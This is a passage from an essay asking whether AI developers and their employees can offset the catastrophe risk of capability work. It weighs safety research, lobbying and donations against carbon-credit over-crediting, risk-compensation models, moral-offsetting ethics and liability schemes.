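In the forest projects, owners earned credits for holding more carbon than the regional average. Those who enrolled tended to have forests lightly logged for decades, so they could collect credits without changing anything. A developer that measures its precautions against the average company's could likewise take credit for precautions it would have taken anyway, if its staff were always going to be more careful than average.

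Some chemical plants earned part of their credits by producing extra waste gas and then destroying it, which was worse than doing nothing. At two Russian projects, output of the gas SF6 rose to as much as 85 times the standard reference value. A developer would be doing something similar if it released a dangerous system and then claimed credit for the defences that system made necessary.

Probst and colleagues did not account for the later loss of stored carbon or for double counting, so the real total may be even lower. They cite a study of 57 forestry projects that received, on average, 26.5 per cent more credits than a sound allowance for later losses would have justified. They also note that more than half of cookstove projects operate in the same areas as projects to prevent deforestation, so two sellers may be claiming the same trees.

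More recent reviews are also critical. Romm, Lezak and Alshamsi (2025), in *Are Carbon Offsets Fixable?*, report that the most widely used programmes often overestimate their effect by a factor of five to ten or more, and conclude that many popular kinds of project can't be fixed. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (2026) draws on six independent evaluations of 44 forest projects and argues that impartial assessors and stricter methods are necessary but not enough, and that someone must also check each project afterwards against a credible account of what would have happened without it.

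One of the older schemes that Romm and colleagues describe shows why assessors need to be impartial. Host countries chose and paid the auditors, and one firm audited projects responsible for 78 per cent of the credits. In a random sample of the projects that firm approved, 77 per cent had made implausible claims of additionality, compared with 12 per cent for the other auditors. AI developers that choose their own evaluators can expect questions about whether those evaluators are impartial.

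Even good evaluators disagree. Two research teams studied the same 26 forest projects using different comparison areas. One found that the projects had achieved 10.5 per cent of what they claimed, and the other found 18.5 per cent. Both teams had satellite images and other forests to compare. Evaluating an AI developer is harder because nobody can observe a world in which it never existed.

The carbon figures don't apply directly to AI, because most safety researchers aren't paid for each percentage point of risk they claim to remove and so have less reason to exaggerate than someone selling credits. But a developer that used its safety work to justify its capability work would have a reason to exaggerate too. The developer in the invented ledger adds 2.0 points of catastrophe risk and claims to remove 2.1. If its safety work achieved the same share of its claims as the carbon credits did,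 it would remove only about 0.35 points and leave people facing an extra 1.65.

Being able to offset a harm may also delay more direct action to reduce it. *Carbon credit markets*, from 10 New Insights in Climate Science, describes a "delay effect" in which companies that buy credits put off cutting their own emissions. For an AI developer, the more direct action would be to slow its capability work.

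### Safety work that sells

A *dual-use* technique makes a model safer and also more capable or more useful to customers. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from a model, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then uses those predictions as scores and trains the first model to produce answers that score well.

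Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down. The method also proved commercially valuable. In 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model that OpenAI had trained with it to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI also used the method to train ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

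RLHF may have added to risk in two ways. It made models more useful, which brought in customers and investment. It also made them better behaved, which may have made companies comfortable releasing stronger models than they otherwise would have. A developer that counts RLHF as safety work must therefore also count the risk it may have added. Still, the world might not be safer without RLHF, because companies would probably have found another way to make chatbots useful, perhaps one that left them harder to control.

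*Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, an essay about research inside leading AI companies, makes the same complaint about techniques for inspecting models, which can also help engineers turn those models into products. Safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, quoted in *AI Safety* (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2024), makes a more moderate claim: safety and general capabilities are often, though not always, "hard to disentangle".

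In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues gave many language models a score for general capability and checked how closely it tracked their scores on each of several safety benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to report progress on safety. On many of the benchmarks, more capable models did better, so a developer could report progress on safety when it had only built a stronger model. Other benchmarks did not follow this pattern. On some that measure whether a model has knowledge useful for making weapons, stronger models looked more dangerous.

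More recently, the protections on OpenAI's Astra made the model safer, but they also made it possible to sell a model in the company's "Critical" tier. By contrast, repairing a flaw in someone else's operating system doesn't make an AI model easier to sell, so that kind of work is more plausibly an offset, even if it attracts less attention than a new way to train models.

### When protection invites more danger

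In one trial that Probst and colleagues reviewed, researchers gave efficient stoves to 96 of 187 Indian households and found no significant drop in their wood use. Many families kept using the old stove too, and some may have cooked larger meals on the new one. Economists call a similar response to safety *risk compensation*. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled most of the benefit. Many later studies in other settings found little or no compensation, though there is strong evidence of it in stock-car racing.

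The economist Philip Trammell asks in *Notes on risk compensation* when this response would be large enough to cancel safety work on AI. In his simplest model, people outside a developer do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses a level of capability, C, knowing that its system will either cause an existential catastrophe or be safe. The chance of survival is

**P = e^(−C/S)**

so it falls as capability rises and increases with safety work. A catastrophe is worth zero to the developer, and survival is worth C + k, where k is the value it places on life without advanced AI. The developer therefore chooses C to maximise

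**e^(−C/S) × (C + k)**

One more unit of capability raises the value of survival by a fraction 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a fraction 1/S. The developer stops adding capability when the two fractions are equal, at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, the developer builds nothing.

Suppose that outsiders double their safety work from 20 units to 40. The effect depends on k:

| Value of life without AI (k) | Capability chosen, S = 20 | Chance of survival | Capability chosen, S = 40 | Chance of survival |
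|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (better than catastrophe) | 10 | 61% | 30 | 47% |
| 0 (as bad as catastrophe) | 20 | 37% | 40 | 37% |
| −10 (worse than catastrophe) | 30 | 22% | 50 | 29% |

Trammell thinks the top row is the most realistic, since few people would rather die than live without advanced AI. In that row, doubling the safety work leads the developer to triple capability, and survival becomes less likely. With only 10 units of safety work, the developer would have built nothing and everyone would have survived. Similarly, if aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first machines, hardly anyone would fly, and fewer people would die in crashes.

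The percentages come from the formula and aren't estimates. A different formula gives different figures, though not always a different pattern. For example, if P = 1 − C²/S and k = 0, the chance of survival is two-thirds however much safety work people do.

The result depends much more heavily on the assumption that capability can increase without limit. Suppose a law or a shortage of chips holds capability at 10 in the top row. Doubling the safety work then raises the chance of survival from 61 to 78 per cent, because the developer can't respond. If the limit is 30, more safety work makes survival less likely until S reaches 40 and more likely after that. This also fits aviation, where better engineering made each flight much safer once planes were safe enough for mass travel, because pilots had little to gain from flying recklessly.

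A reader objected that safety work could not speed AI companies up, because they were already building about as much as they could and fears about safety were not slowing them down. Trammell largely agreed, but expected this to change as systems became more powerful and dangerous. That change may have begun in 2026. When OpenAI delays a release to finish its protections, or Anthropic postpones a training run while engineers move to safety teams, better safety research would let the company go ahead sooner.

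Some safety policies build in this response. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, tied each new level of capability to adequate protections. If "adequate" means keeping risk below a fixed limit, a safety breakthrough lets the company advance faster at the same level of risk. People get the benefits of more capable AI sooner, but they are no safer unless the company also lowers the limit.

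Overestimating the value of safety work makes matters worse. If the developer in the top row believes that 20 units of safety work are as good as 40, it chooses a capability of 30 instead of 10, and the chance of survival drops from 61 to 22 per cent. Evaluations that show how dangerous a model is can therefore help more than a technique that reassures people. The reader who raised the objection thought that much technical safety research already serves this purpose by helping companies agree on how large the risks are.

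Trammell guesses that compensation is usually only partial. People who measure the effects of safety measures usually find some improvement. Compensation also takes time, and people are safer in the meantime. He recommends work that makes moderately capable systems safer but does less for the most dangerous ones, so that companies have less reason to build those.

A developer that wants to offset its risk is most likely to leave out the response of other companies. The first row of the ledger already includes its own capability work, whatever prompted it. But suppose the developer publishes a method that doubles S for a rival in the top row. It might expect to raise the chance of survival by 17 points, from 61 to 78 per cent, only for the rival's response to turn that gain into a 14-point fall. The rival would consider itself better off, because it values the extra capability more than the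 lost safety. Everyone else would bear the risk without having agreed to the trade.

### Chalk for a climber who will fall

The philosopher Cappelen and his colleagues argue that safety work could make things worse even if no developer consciously trades safety for capability. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet off the ground, she asks you for chalk. They say you shouldn't give it to her, because it would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would die instead of breaking a few bones.

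Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. *Certain Failure.* A safety failure will occur. They define this as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. *Getting Worse.* The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we expect the world to be.
3. *Comparison.* We expect AI to be more powerful at its first failure if we provide safety measures than if we don't.
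4. *Common Decency.* If we expect things to go worse if we do something than if we don't, we shouldn't do it.

It follows that we shouldn't provide the safety measures. The paper presents this as a puzzle, in which anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Its argument isn't against safety measures in general, since sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't gradually make the instruments more dangerous.

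*Optimists* reject the premise that failure is certain, because they think safety can improve faster than danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this. Every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people or equipment. Few courses of action achieve near-perfect safety, whereas almost any misuse of great power does damage. And if AI helps with both safety and harm, the balance between them will fluctuate, and one period when harm has the advantage is enough for a disaster.

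These are good reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. If safety work offers a reasonable chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether, people have to weigh that chance against the greater damage if it fails. If extinction is the worst outcome, there is also a limit to how much worse a failure can get. The authors accept that a climber who is already high enough to die from a fall loses nothing by climbing higher, though they suggest that AI might do things worse than killing everyone. If AI's first failure would kill everyone even without safety work, safety work can hardly make it worse.

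*Mitigators* reject the premise that later failures are worse, because we could put nets under the climber. Cappelen and colleagues don't object to ordinary measures such as developing antivirals, but they think damage is harder to repair than to prevent, and that deaths can't be repaired at all. They also warn that nets may encourage people to climb. They concede that some measures would both help the climber go higher and protect her if she fell, such as handles fixed to the rock that she could grab on the way down.

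*Holists* accept that safety work may make the first failure worse but say we should judge it by everything that happens, not just the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving it makes the first successful attack 15 times as deadly, but you should still save it. Cappelen and colleagues agree about the village but reply that with AI we can't be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and that a safer-looking technology might attract more money and make the worst disaster happen sooner.

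Other holists think that people would learn more from a serious first failure than from a mild one. The reply is that if chalk is bad for one climb, it is bad for every climb. This reply seems hasty, because the lessons of one fall could change whether and how anyone climbs again. The same point weakens the argument against safety measures, because an early, limited disaster protects people from a later one only if it makes companies or governments stop, and they might carry on.

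Unlike the person with the chalk, a developer is also the climber and can come down. If it believed all four premises, it would have a reason to stop building more powerful systems, but no reason to keep building them without protections.

### Laws as offsets

Trammell's model suggests that safety work does the most good when something else limits capability, and only governments can impose such a limit on every company. A developer that helped pass a law limiting capability might therefore reduce risk more than it could through research that its rivals would use to go faster. Barry and Cullity would still deny it credit, because restraining rivals is forestalling. We can judge whether any developer has done this by looking at what the companies have asked for.

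AI developers' record on regulation is mixed. In March 2025, OpenAI and Google urged the White House to override state AI laws with federal policy. That summer, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing such state laws, Amodei opposed it in *The New York Times*, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, while Meta refused.

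In September 2025, Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The governor signed it three weeks later. OpenAI had asked him in August to treat companies as complying with state rules if they had already made similar commitments to the federal government or under the European code.

The companies and their leaders have also spent money on elections. Greg Brockman was among the first backers of Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state regulation. It began in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Meta set up its own political funds to support candidates friendly to the industry. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI was pushing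 for mandatory national safety rules.

OpenAI's request for rules is welcome if the rules would be strong, but a request alone doesn't reduce anyone's risk. It counts toward an offset only to the extent that it made a good law more likely.

### Did the advocacy change anything?

The Senate's vote shows how hard this is to establish. The 99 to 1 vote against the ban suggests that no single opponent made the difference. But days earlier, senators had been negotiating a shorter ban, so early opposition may have mattered more than the final count suggests. Amodei was also one of many opponents, including state officials from both parties. If each of them claimed to have stopped the ban, they would be counting the same success many times.

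A developer could provide better evidence by publishing the letters and draft amendments it sent to legislators, so that outsiders could see whether it made the final law stronger or weaker. Legislators could also say whose support persuaded them, although they may have reasons to flatter a donor. Support means more if the law would burden the company and if the company gives its support while the outcome is in doubt. A company that endorses a bill already certain to pass gets publicity without affecting whether it passes.

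When SB 53 passed, the leading developers had already published safety frameworks, and they were already doing much of what the law requires. The law could still reduce risk by making companies without a framework write one, and by making it harder for the others to drop theirs, which had been voluntary. A developer that wanted credit for the law would have to estimate how much it reduced risk in these ways, and how much of the responsibility for the law was its own.

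That share may be small. Suppose, with invented figures, that a national law would lower the chance of catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points but override state laws that would have lowered it by 0.3. The net reduction is then 0.2 points. If a developer's support raises the law's chance of passing from 40 to 50 per cent, that support lowers the expected risk by 0.02 points, a hundredth of the 2.0 points that the developer in the ledger adds.

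Lobbying against other rules should be counted too. If that developer also helped to defeat a different law that would have lowered the risk by 0.5 points, and cut that law's chance of passing from 50 to 40 per cent, it added 0.05 points of risk. Its support for the first law removed only 0.02 points, so its advocacy as a whole raised the risk by 0.03 points, even if it talked mostly about the law it supported. The developer does worse still under Barry and Cullity's theory, which would count the 0.05 points against it but give it no credit for the 0.02.

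A company may have good reasons to oppose a rule with "safety" in its title. In Gan's model, reserving compute for safety research backfires if the research achieves nothing. Fifty conflicting state laws might also work less well than one national law. An assessment of a developer's effect on risk should therefore count its opposition to a rule according to how the rule would have changed the risk. A developer that opposes a rule on these grounds should be able to say which stricter or better rule it would accept instead.

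Donations by executives are harder to attribute to a company. OpenAI could reasonably say that it doesn't control how Brockman, its president, spends his own money. But if OpenAI wants credit when its leaders call for limits on superintelligence, it can't treat their political spending as private when that spending helps defeat such limits.

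## Donations by meat eaters and by AI company staff

Most people who try moral offsetting use their own money, usually to offset eating meat. Foerster's analysis centers on a man called Jeff, who gave up meat because farming hurts animals. Jeff calculates that a year of eating meat does animals about as much harm as a $200 donation to animal charities would prevent. He would much rather pay than go without meat, so he starts eating it again and gives $200 a year more than he otherwise would. Scott Alexander's *Ethics Offsets*, the essay about the rich man who commits a murder and saves ten lives, had raised the general idea in 2015.

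Jeff has to estimate both how much harm his diet does and how much good the charity does, and he could be badly wrong about either. With eggs, he can match the offset to the harm more closely. Suppose a farmer could keep hens in good conditions for an extra $2 per dozen eggs. Jeff buys a dozen eggs from caged hens and pays the farmer $2, and the farmer sells a dozen of the better eggs at the ordinary price to someone who didn't ask for them. Caged hens then lay no more eggs than if Jeff had bought the better ones himself. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a scheme along these lines in *Robust egg offsetting* (2021). Under this scheme, nobody has to compare a hen's suffering with the effects of a charity's campaign.

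On Barry and Cullity's theory, Jeff would get no credit for this, because he is only preventing harm that another shopper would have caused. That is hard to accept when the hens are no worse off than if he had bought the better eggs.

### Which moral theories allow it

Almost no one thinks Jeff's donation is wrong. A comment under *the case for offsetting meat consumption* points out that the dispute is over whether donating makes eating the meat permissible. Foerster works out what several moral theories imply, without taking a side on which is true.

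| Theory | An act is permissible if | Can Jeff offset? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximising consequentialism, "possibilist" | it belongs to the best set of acts the agent could perform | No |
| Maximising consequentialism, "actualist" | what would happen if the agent did it is at least as good as what would happen otherwise | Yes, if he would not donate as a vegetarian |
| Satisficing consequentialism, judged over a life | the agent's acts together do enough good | Yes, if they do |
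| Satisficing consequentialism, judged act by act | that act alone does enough good | No |
| Rule consequentialism, compliance version | it fits the rules that would do most good if people followed them | Arguably not |
| Rule consequentialism, acceptance version | it fits the rules that would do most good if people accepted them | Perhaps |
| Kantian ethics | it treats every person as an end and never merely as a means | Arguably not |

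The first two rows differ because Jeff *could* be a vegetarian and donate, but if he were a vegetarian he *would* keep the $200. The actualist version lets people do needless harm as long as they would otherwise have done less good, which some philosophers regard as a reason to reject it. It would also favour an engineer who would give nothing away if she stopped working on frontier models.

The two versions of rule consequentialism differ because people don't follow every rule they accept. If everyone complied, a rule requiring people to skip meat and also donate would do more good than a rule that let them eat meat and offset it by donating. But more people might follow the rule that allowed offsetting.

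Kantian ethics allows a limited form of offsetting. We have an "imperfect" duty to help others, which we must fulfil sometimes but not always, so helping Gail can make it permissible not to help Ben. But helping people can't make it permissible to intentionally harm anyone, because the duty not to do that always applies.

Someone who believes in offsetting can still set strict conditions for it. They might require the moral reason for the donation to be two or three times as strong as the reason against the harmful act. They might also require the donation to go beyond the donor's duty, since Jeff can't make up for eating meat by refraining from murder, which he already has a duty to do.

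Even if eating meat is still wrong when Jeff donates, the donation might cancel the blame for it. Foerster thinks this depends on Jeff's motive. If Jeff donates only to keep his moral record clean, he deserves no praise that could offset the blame. If he donates partly because he cares about animals, he deserves some praise, and a large enough sacrifice could make up for a weak motive. Giving a kidney to a stranger normally deserves so much praise that even 5 per cent of it might outweigh the blame for eating meat. By the same reasoning, an engineer who donates only to quiet her conscience does less to offset her blame than one who donates because she is worried about the people at risk.

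### Doing what you can without claiming an offset

Foerster contrasts offsetting with what he calls *moral triaging*. Suppose you realise that you are failing to fulfil 17 duties and know that you will give up before you have dealt with them all. If the most important one would take all the effort you are willing to make, you might do more good by starting with two easier duties that together matter more. Foerster recommends ranking duties by how much fulfilling them achieves relative to the effort it takes or the wellbeing you lose.

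If Jeff finds it easier to donate than to give up meat, and the two are equally important, he should donate first. He may never give up meat, but he still has a duty to do so, and unlike an offsetter, he doesn't claim that donating makes eating meat permissible.

One could object that nobody should plan to do wrong. Foerster replies that someone who triages is planning for the possibility of failing, and that the plan tells them to continue down the list if they have more willpower than expected.

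An engineer who thinks her job is probably wrong but knows she won't leave it can still apply triage by asking which use of her salary would help most. A company can reason this way too, but it should not then present its safety budget as a justification for its capability work.

### A pledge for AI company staff

People concerned about AI risk have discussed online whether employees of AI companies should pledge part of their pay to safety causes to offset some or all of the harm their capability work does. It is hard to determine how much they would have to give, and the answers so far are guesses.

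One guess was that an average AI company employee would need to donate around 100 per cent of their pay to offset the harm of their work, with large differences between people. This was based on the assumptions that a unit of safety work does about 20 times as much good as a unit of capability work does harm, but that money is a poor way of getting safety work done. If a donated dollar bought as much safety work as a dollar of salary buys capability work, donating 5 per cent of pay would be enough. The 100 per cent figure implies that a donated dollar buys only a twentieth as much.

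Another guess was that one typical new safety researcher offsets about 100 new capability researchers. With the same twentyfold loss, the break-even donation would then be 20 per cent of pay, four-fifths less than under the earlier guess.

The pledge's proposer suggested 10 per cent as a way to change how the whole industry spends its money. The proposer roughly estimates that the industry spends 1,000 times as much on capabilities as on safety, and that a universal 10 per cent pledge would bring the ratio down to about ten to one. The ratio would fall that far only if all capability spending went on pay. If pay is a fifth of it and the rest goes on chips, electricity and other costs, the ratio would fall to nearly 50 to one. That would still be a very large change, but it wouldn't show whether any individual employee had offset anything.

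If no other job would pay an employee enough to make the donation, she is in the same position as the business traveller in John and colleagues' example. She has to argue that taking the job is the lesser evil rather than claim an offset.

### Objections to the pledge

Some people in the discussion thought that nothing could offset helping to build a technology that might end the world, and that some harms can't be priced in dollars. A single employee causes only a small part of that risk, but that part is still large in absolute terms. Suppose the developer in the invented ledger, whose capability work adds 2.0 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, has 5,000 employees who share responsibility equally. Each adds 0.0004 percentage points, or 32,000 expected deaths if the catastrophe is extinction.

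In the median estimate described earlier, one safety researcher removes 0.001 points of risk, so the employee would need to pay for roughly two-fifths of a researcher. In the cautious estimate, she would need to pay for about 400. Someone on a high salary could afford the first but not the second. The objection that the harm has no price is therefore too strong, but nobody knows the price to within a factor of a thousand. She also still has to answer the villagers' complaint to the engineer, that she should have done the protective work without adding the risk.

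A second objection is that putting a price on an obligation weakens it. If courts let people pay to offset a murder, the rich would treat murder as an expense. A post on the blog of Oxford's Uehiro Centre generally favours moral offsets but excludes acts such as assault, on the grounds that we shouldn't give ourselves any kind of permission to commit them. But governments charge for pollution and license gambling without persuading everybody that these are harmless. A price can, however, undermine a rule that campaigners are still trying to establish, as with meat.

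Staff could avoid this problem by promising to change what they do at work. Another pledge, proposed online, would have safety staff refuse capability work, check that each project does more good than harm even if the company calls it safety work, and resist the promotions and respect that capability work brings. They would also keep in touch with people outside the companies whose judgement on safety they trust. This pledge is hard to enforce, and an employee under pressure may find an excuse to break it, but it doesn't let her make up for harmful work by donating money.

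One objection is that an employee's donation to AI safety groups may depend on the same belief as her choice of job. Suppose she took the job because she thinks a careful developer at the frontier makes everybody safer. If she gives to organisations that share this belief and it is mistaken, her donation may do harm for the same reason as her job. She could instead give to a group campaigning for strict limits on developers, including her employer. The table shows invented changes in risk, in arbitrary units, where negative numbers mean people are safer.

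| | If the developer's strategy works | If it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Her job | −3 | +3 |
| Donation to a like-minded group | −2 | +1 |
| Donation to a group seeking limits | +2 | −3 |
| Job and like-minded donation | −5 | +4 |
| Job and donation for limits | −1 | 0 |

If the strategy is as likely to work as to backfire, both combinations lower the risk by 0.5 units on average, so people in danger have no reason to prefer the donation for limits. But if its real chance of working is only one in four, the job and the like-minded donation raise the risk by 1.75 units on average, whereas the job and the donation for limits still lower it by 0.25. Hedging protects other people from the employee's overconfidence, which is quite likely when the employee's salary depends on the strategy.

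Finally, a donor who believes in the cause has more reason to keep her job. If her salary pays for research she thinks could save lives, resigning would mean losing her income and no longer funding that research. She may do whatever the company asks to keep the job. The problem is worse if she has promised to donate shares, because the value of her gift rises when the company does well.

One drastic remedy is to give nearly everything she earns above about $100,000 a year to an arbitrarily chosen charity, so that neither greed nor idealism ties her to the job. But this would waste money that could have done a lot of good. She could keep more of that benefit by instead writing down, before she starts, what would make her resign, and selling her shares as soon as she is allowed to.

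### Whether giving makes people feel free to do harm

Psychologists call it *moral self-licensing* when people do something good, feel better about themselves and then allow themselves something worse. The Uehiro Centre post gives the example of a shopper who buys free-range eggs and then chooses less environmentally friendly products. Researchers disagree about how strong the effect is, and journals' preference for positive results may have exaggerated it.

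The post argues that automatic offsets could counteract licensing. If every doubtful purchase triggered a donation that more than made up for it, people who felt licensed to misbehave would end up doing more good. This works only if the donation amounts are correct and the donations aren't what makes people feel free to misbehave.

Some field evidence comes from people who paid for cleaner energy. Kuhn and Uler (2017), in *Behavioral Sources of the Demand for Carbon Offsets*, describe a study of households that joined a green electricity programme. Those that bought the minimum amount then used 2.5 per cent more electricity, though their emissions still fell overall. Those that bought more did not change their use. In a Californian carbon offset programme, many customers also used more electricity after they signed up.

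An increase of that size would matter to a developer that reduces risk only slightly overall. The developer in the ledger lowers it by only 0.1 points. If its safety work made its staff comfortable enough to add 2.5 per cent more risk, that reduction would be halved, and an increase of 5 per cent would eliminate it.

Kuhn and Uler tested a related question in the laboratory. In each session, six student buyers and six sellers traded on a computerised market. Each trade cost every one of the 12 participants 4 tokens, or 48 in total. After five rounds, some groups could also pay to undo the damage after each round. Removing one token of the total damage cost half a token in some sessions and a sixth of a token in others. Since the benefit was shared among 12 people, a purely selfish player would never have paid.

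| Price of removing one token of damage | Average trades per round | Damage offset |
|---|---|---|
| No offsets available | 25.3 | None |
| 1/2 token | 25.2 | About 6% |
| 1/6 token | 24.8 | About 38% |

The students traded about as much with offsets as without them, so the chance to undo damage did not lead them to cause more or less of it. At the higher price, undoing the damage from one trade cost 24 tokens. About three trades per round were worth less than that to the people who made them, so it would have been cheaper for the group to skip those trades than to offset them. Kuhn and Uler (2018), the published version of the study, concludes that offsets raised people's earnings by removing some of the damage afterwards but did not increase economic efficiency.

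Students who reported more volunteering, recycling or blood donation bought more offsets when they had caused more damage themselves, while those who reported the least responded more to the total damage, whoever had caused it. A pledge that asks staff to make up for their own work might therefore appeal strongly to some of them but not to others.

The experiment gives only limited reassurance about licensing. It had just three sessions at each price, so it could have missed a modest change in trading. The students also knew exactly how much damage they had caused and suffered from it themselves, whereas a developer doesn't know how much risk it adds or removes, and other people bear most of that risk.

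Some of the findings probably do carry over to AI developers. A trader in a competitive market gains little by holding back while others carry on, and developers often describe their own position this way. Even when each token spent removed six tokens of damage, the students left more than 60 per cent of the damage in place. Developers that rely on voluntary safety spending may likewise leave much of their risk in place, even when it would be cheap to remove.

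Moral licensing is harder to apply to a company, because a company has no conscience. It could still affect employees and the board members who approve a release, since having a safety team might make them less uneasy about a dangerous project. But outsiders would have trouble telling this apart from deliberate risk compensation.

### Who should judge the balance

In Gilbert and Sullivan's comic opera *Ruddigore*, a baronet who has to commit a crime every day commits it early in the morning and spends the rest of the day doing good. He builds an orphanage after stealing a child and endows a bishopric after robbing a bank. Part of the joke is that he decides for himself how much good makes up for each crime.

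People who buy offsets may not check what they are getting. *Willingness to Pay for Carbon Mitigation* (Rodemeier, 2023) reports an experiment with 255,000 customers of a delivery service, who could pay to offset their emissions. More customers bought offsets when the price fell, but the amount of carbon removed did not affect demand. They may have cared about the carbon but failed to notice or understand the figures. Either way, a seller with such customers gains little by removing more carbon. A developer that judges its own safety work has a similar weakness, since it can see what the work costs much more easily than what it achieves.

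The Uehiro Centre post describes two ways to set offsets. People could set their own with expert advice, or they could leave the decision to experts they choose, who would offer packages such as a full offset, with or without an extra 5 or 10 per cent. The second is better, but people could still choose lenient experts. Staff who make a pledge could reduce this problem by letting people outside the industry, who gain nothing from its growth, pick the percentage and the recipients.

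For a company, the equivalent is an outside auditor, who can check whether the developer spent what it promised and whether its safeguards work, and can challenge its estimates. But a developer that selects and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as has happened with carbon credits. An auditor also has no authority to decide how much risk the public should accept.

A regulator does have that authority, at least over its own citizens, and could use it to set a price. One way is to hold developers legally liable for the harm they cause and require them to insure against it. Insurers risk their own money, so they have reason to inspect developers closely and charge more for dangerous practices. Daniel Filan and others favour "AI doom liability", which would extend the idea to the worst outcomes.

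Like compensation, ordinary liability is no use after an extinction, so the law would have to charge for the risk beforehand or add a penalty for smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction and a one-in-100 chance of causing a survivable accident through the same kind of failure. The extinction risk amounts to eight expected deaths, or $80 million at the $10 million per life that US policymakers use. To charge the developer that much on average, a court would have to impose an $8 billion penalty for each accident, which a large company could pay or insure against.

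If the chance of extinction were one in 100,000, the penalty would have to be $80 trillion. No company or insurer could pay that, and a penalty that large would deter a developer no more than one just big enough to bankrupt it. Liability can therefore make developers more careful about small risks, but for a risk as large as the one in the ledger, the regulator has to decide whether the developer may impose it at all.
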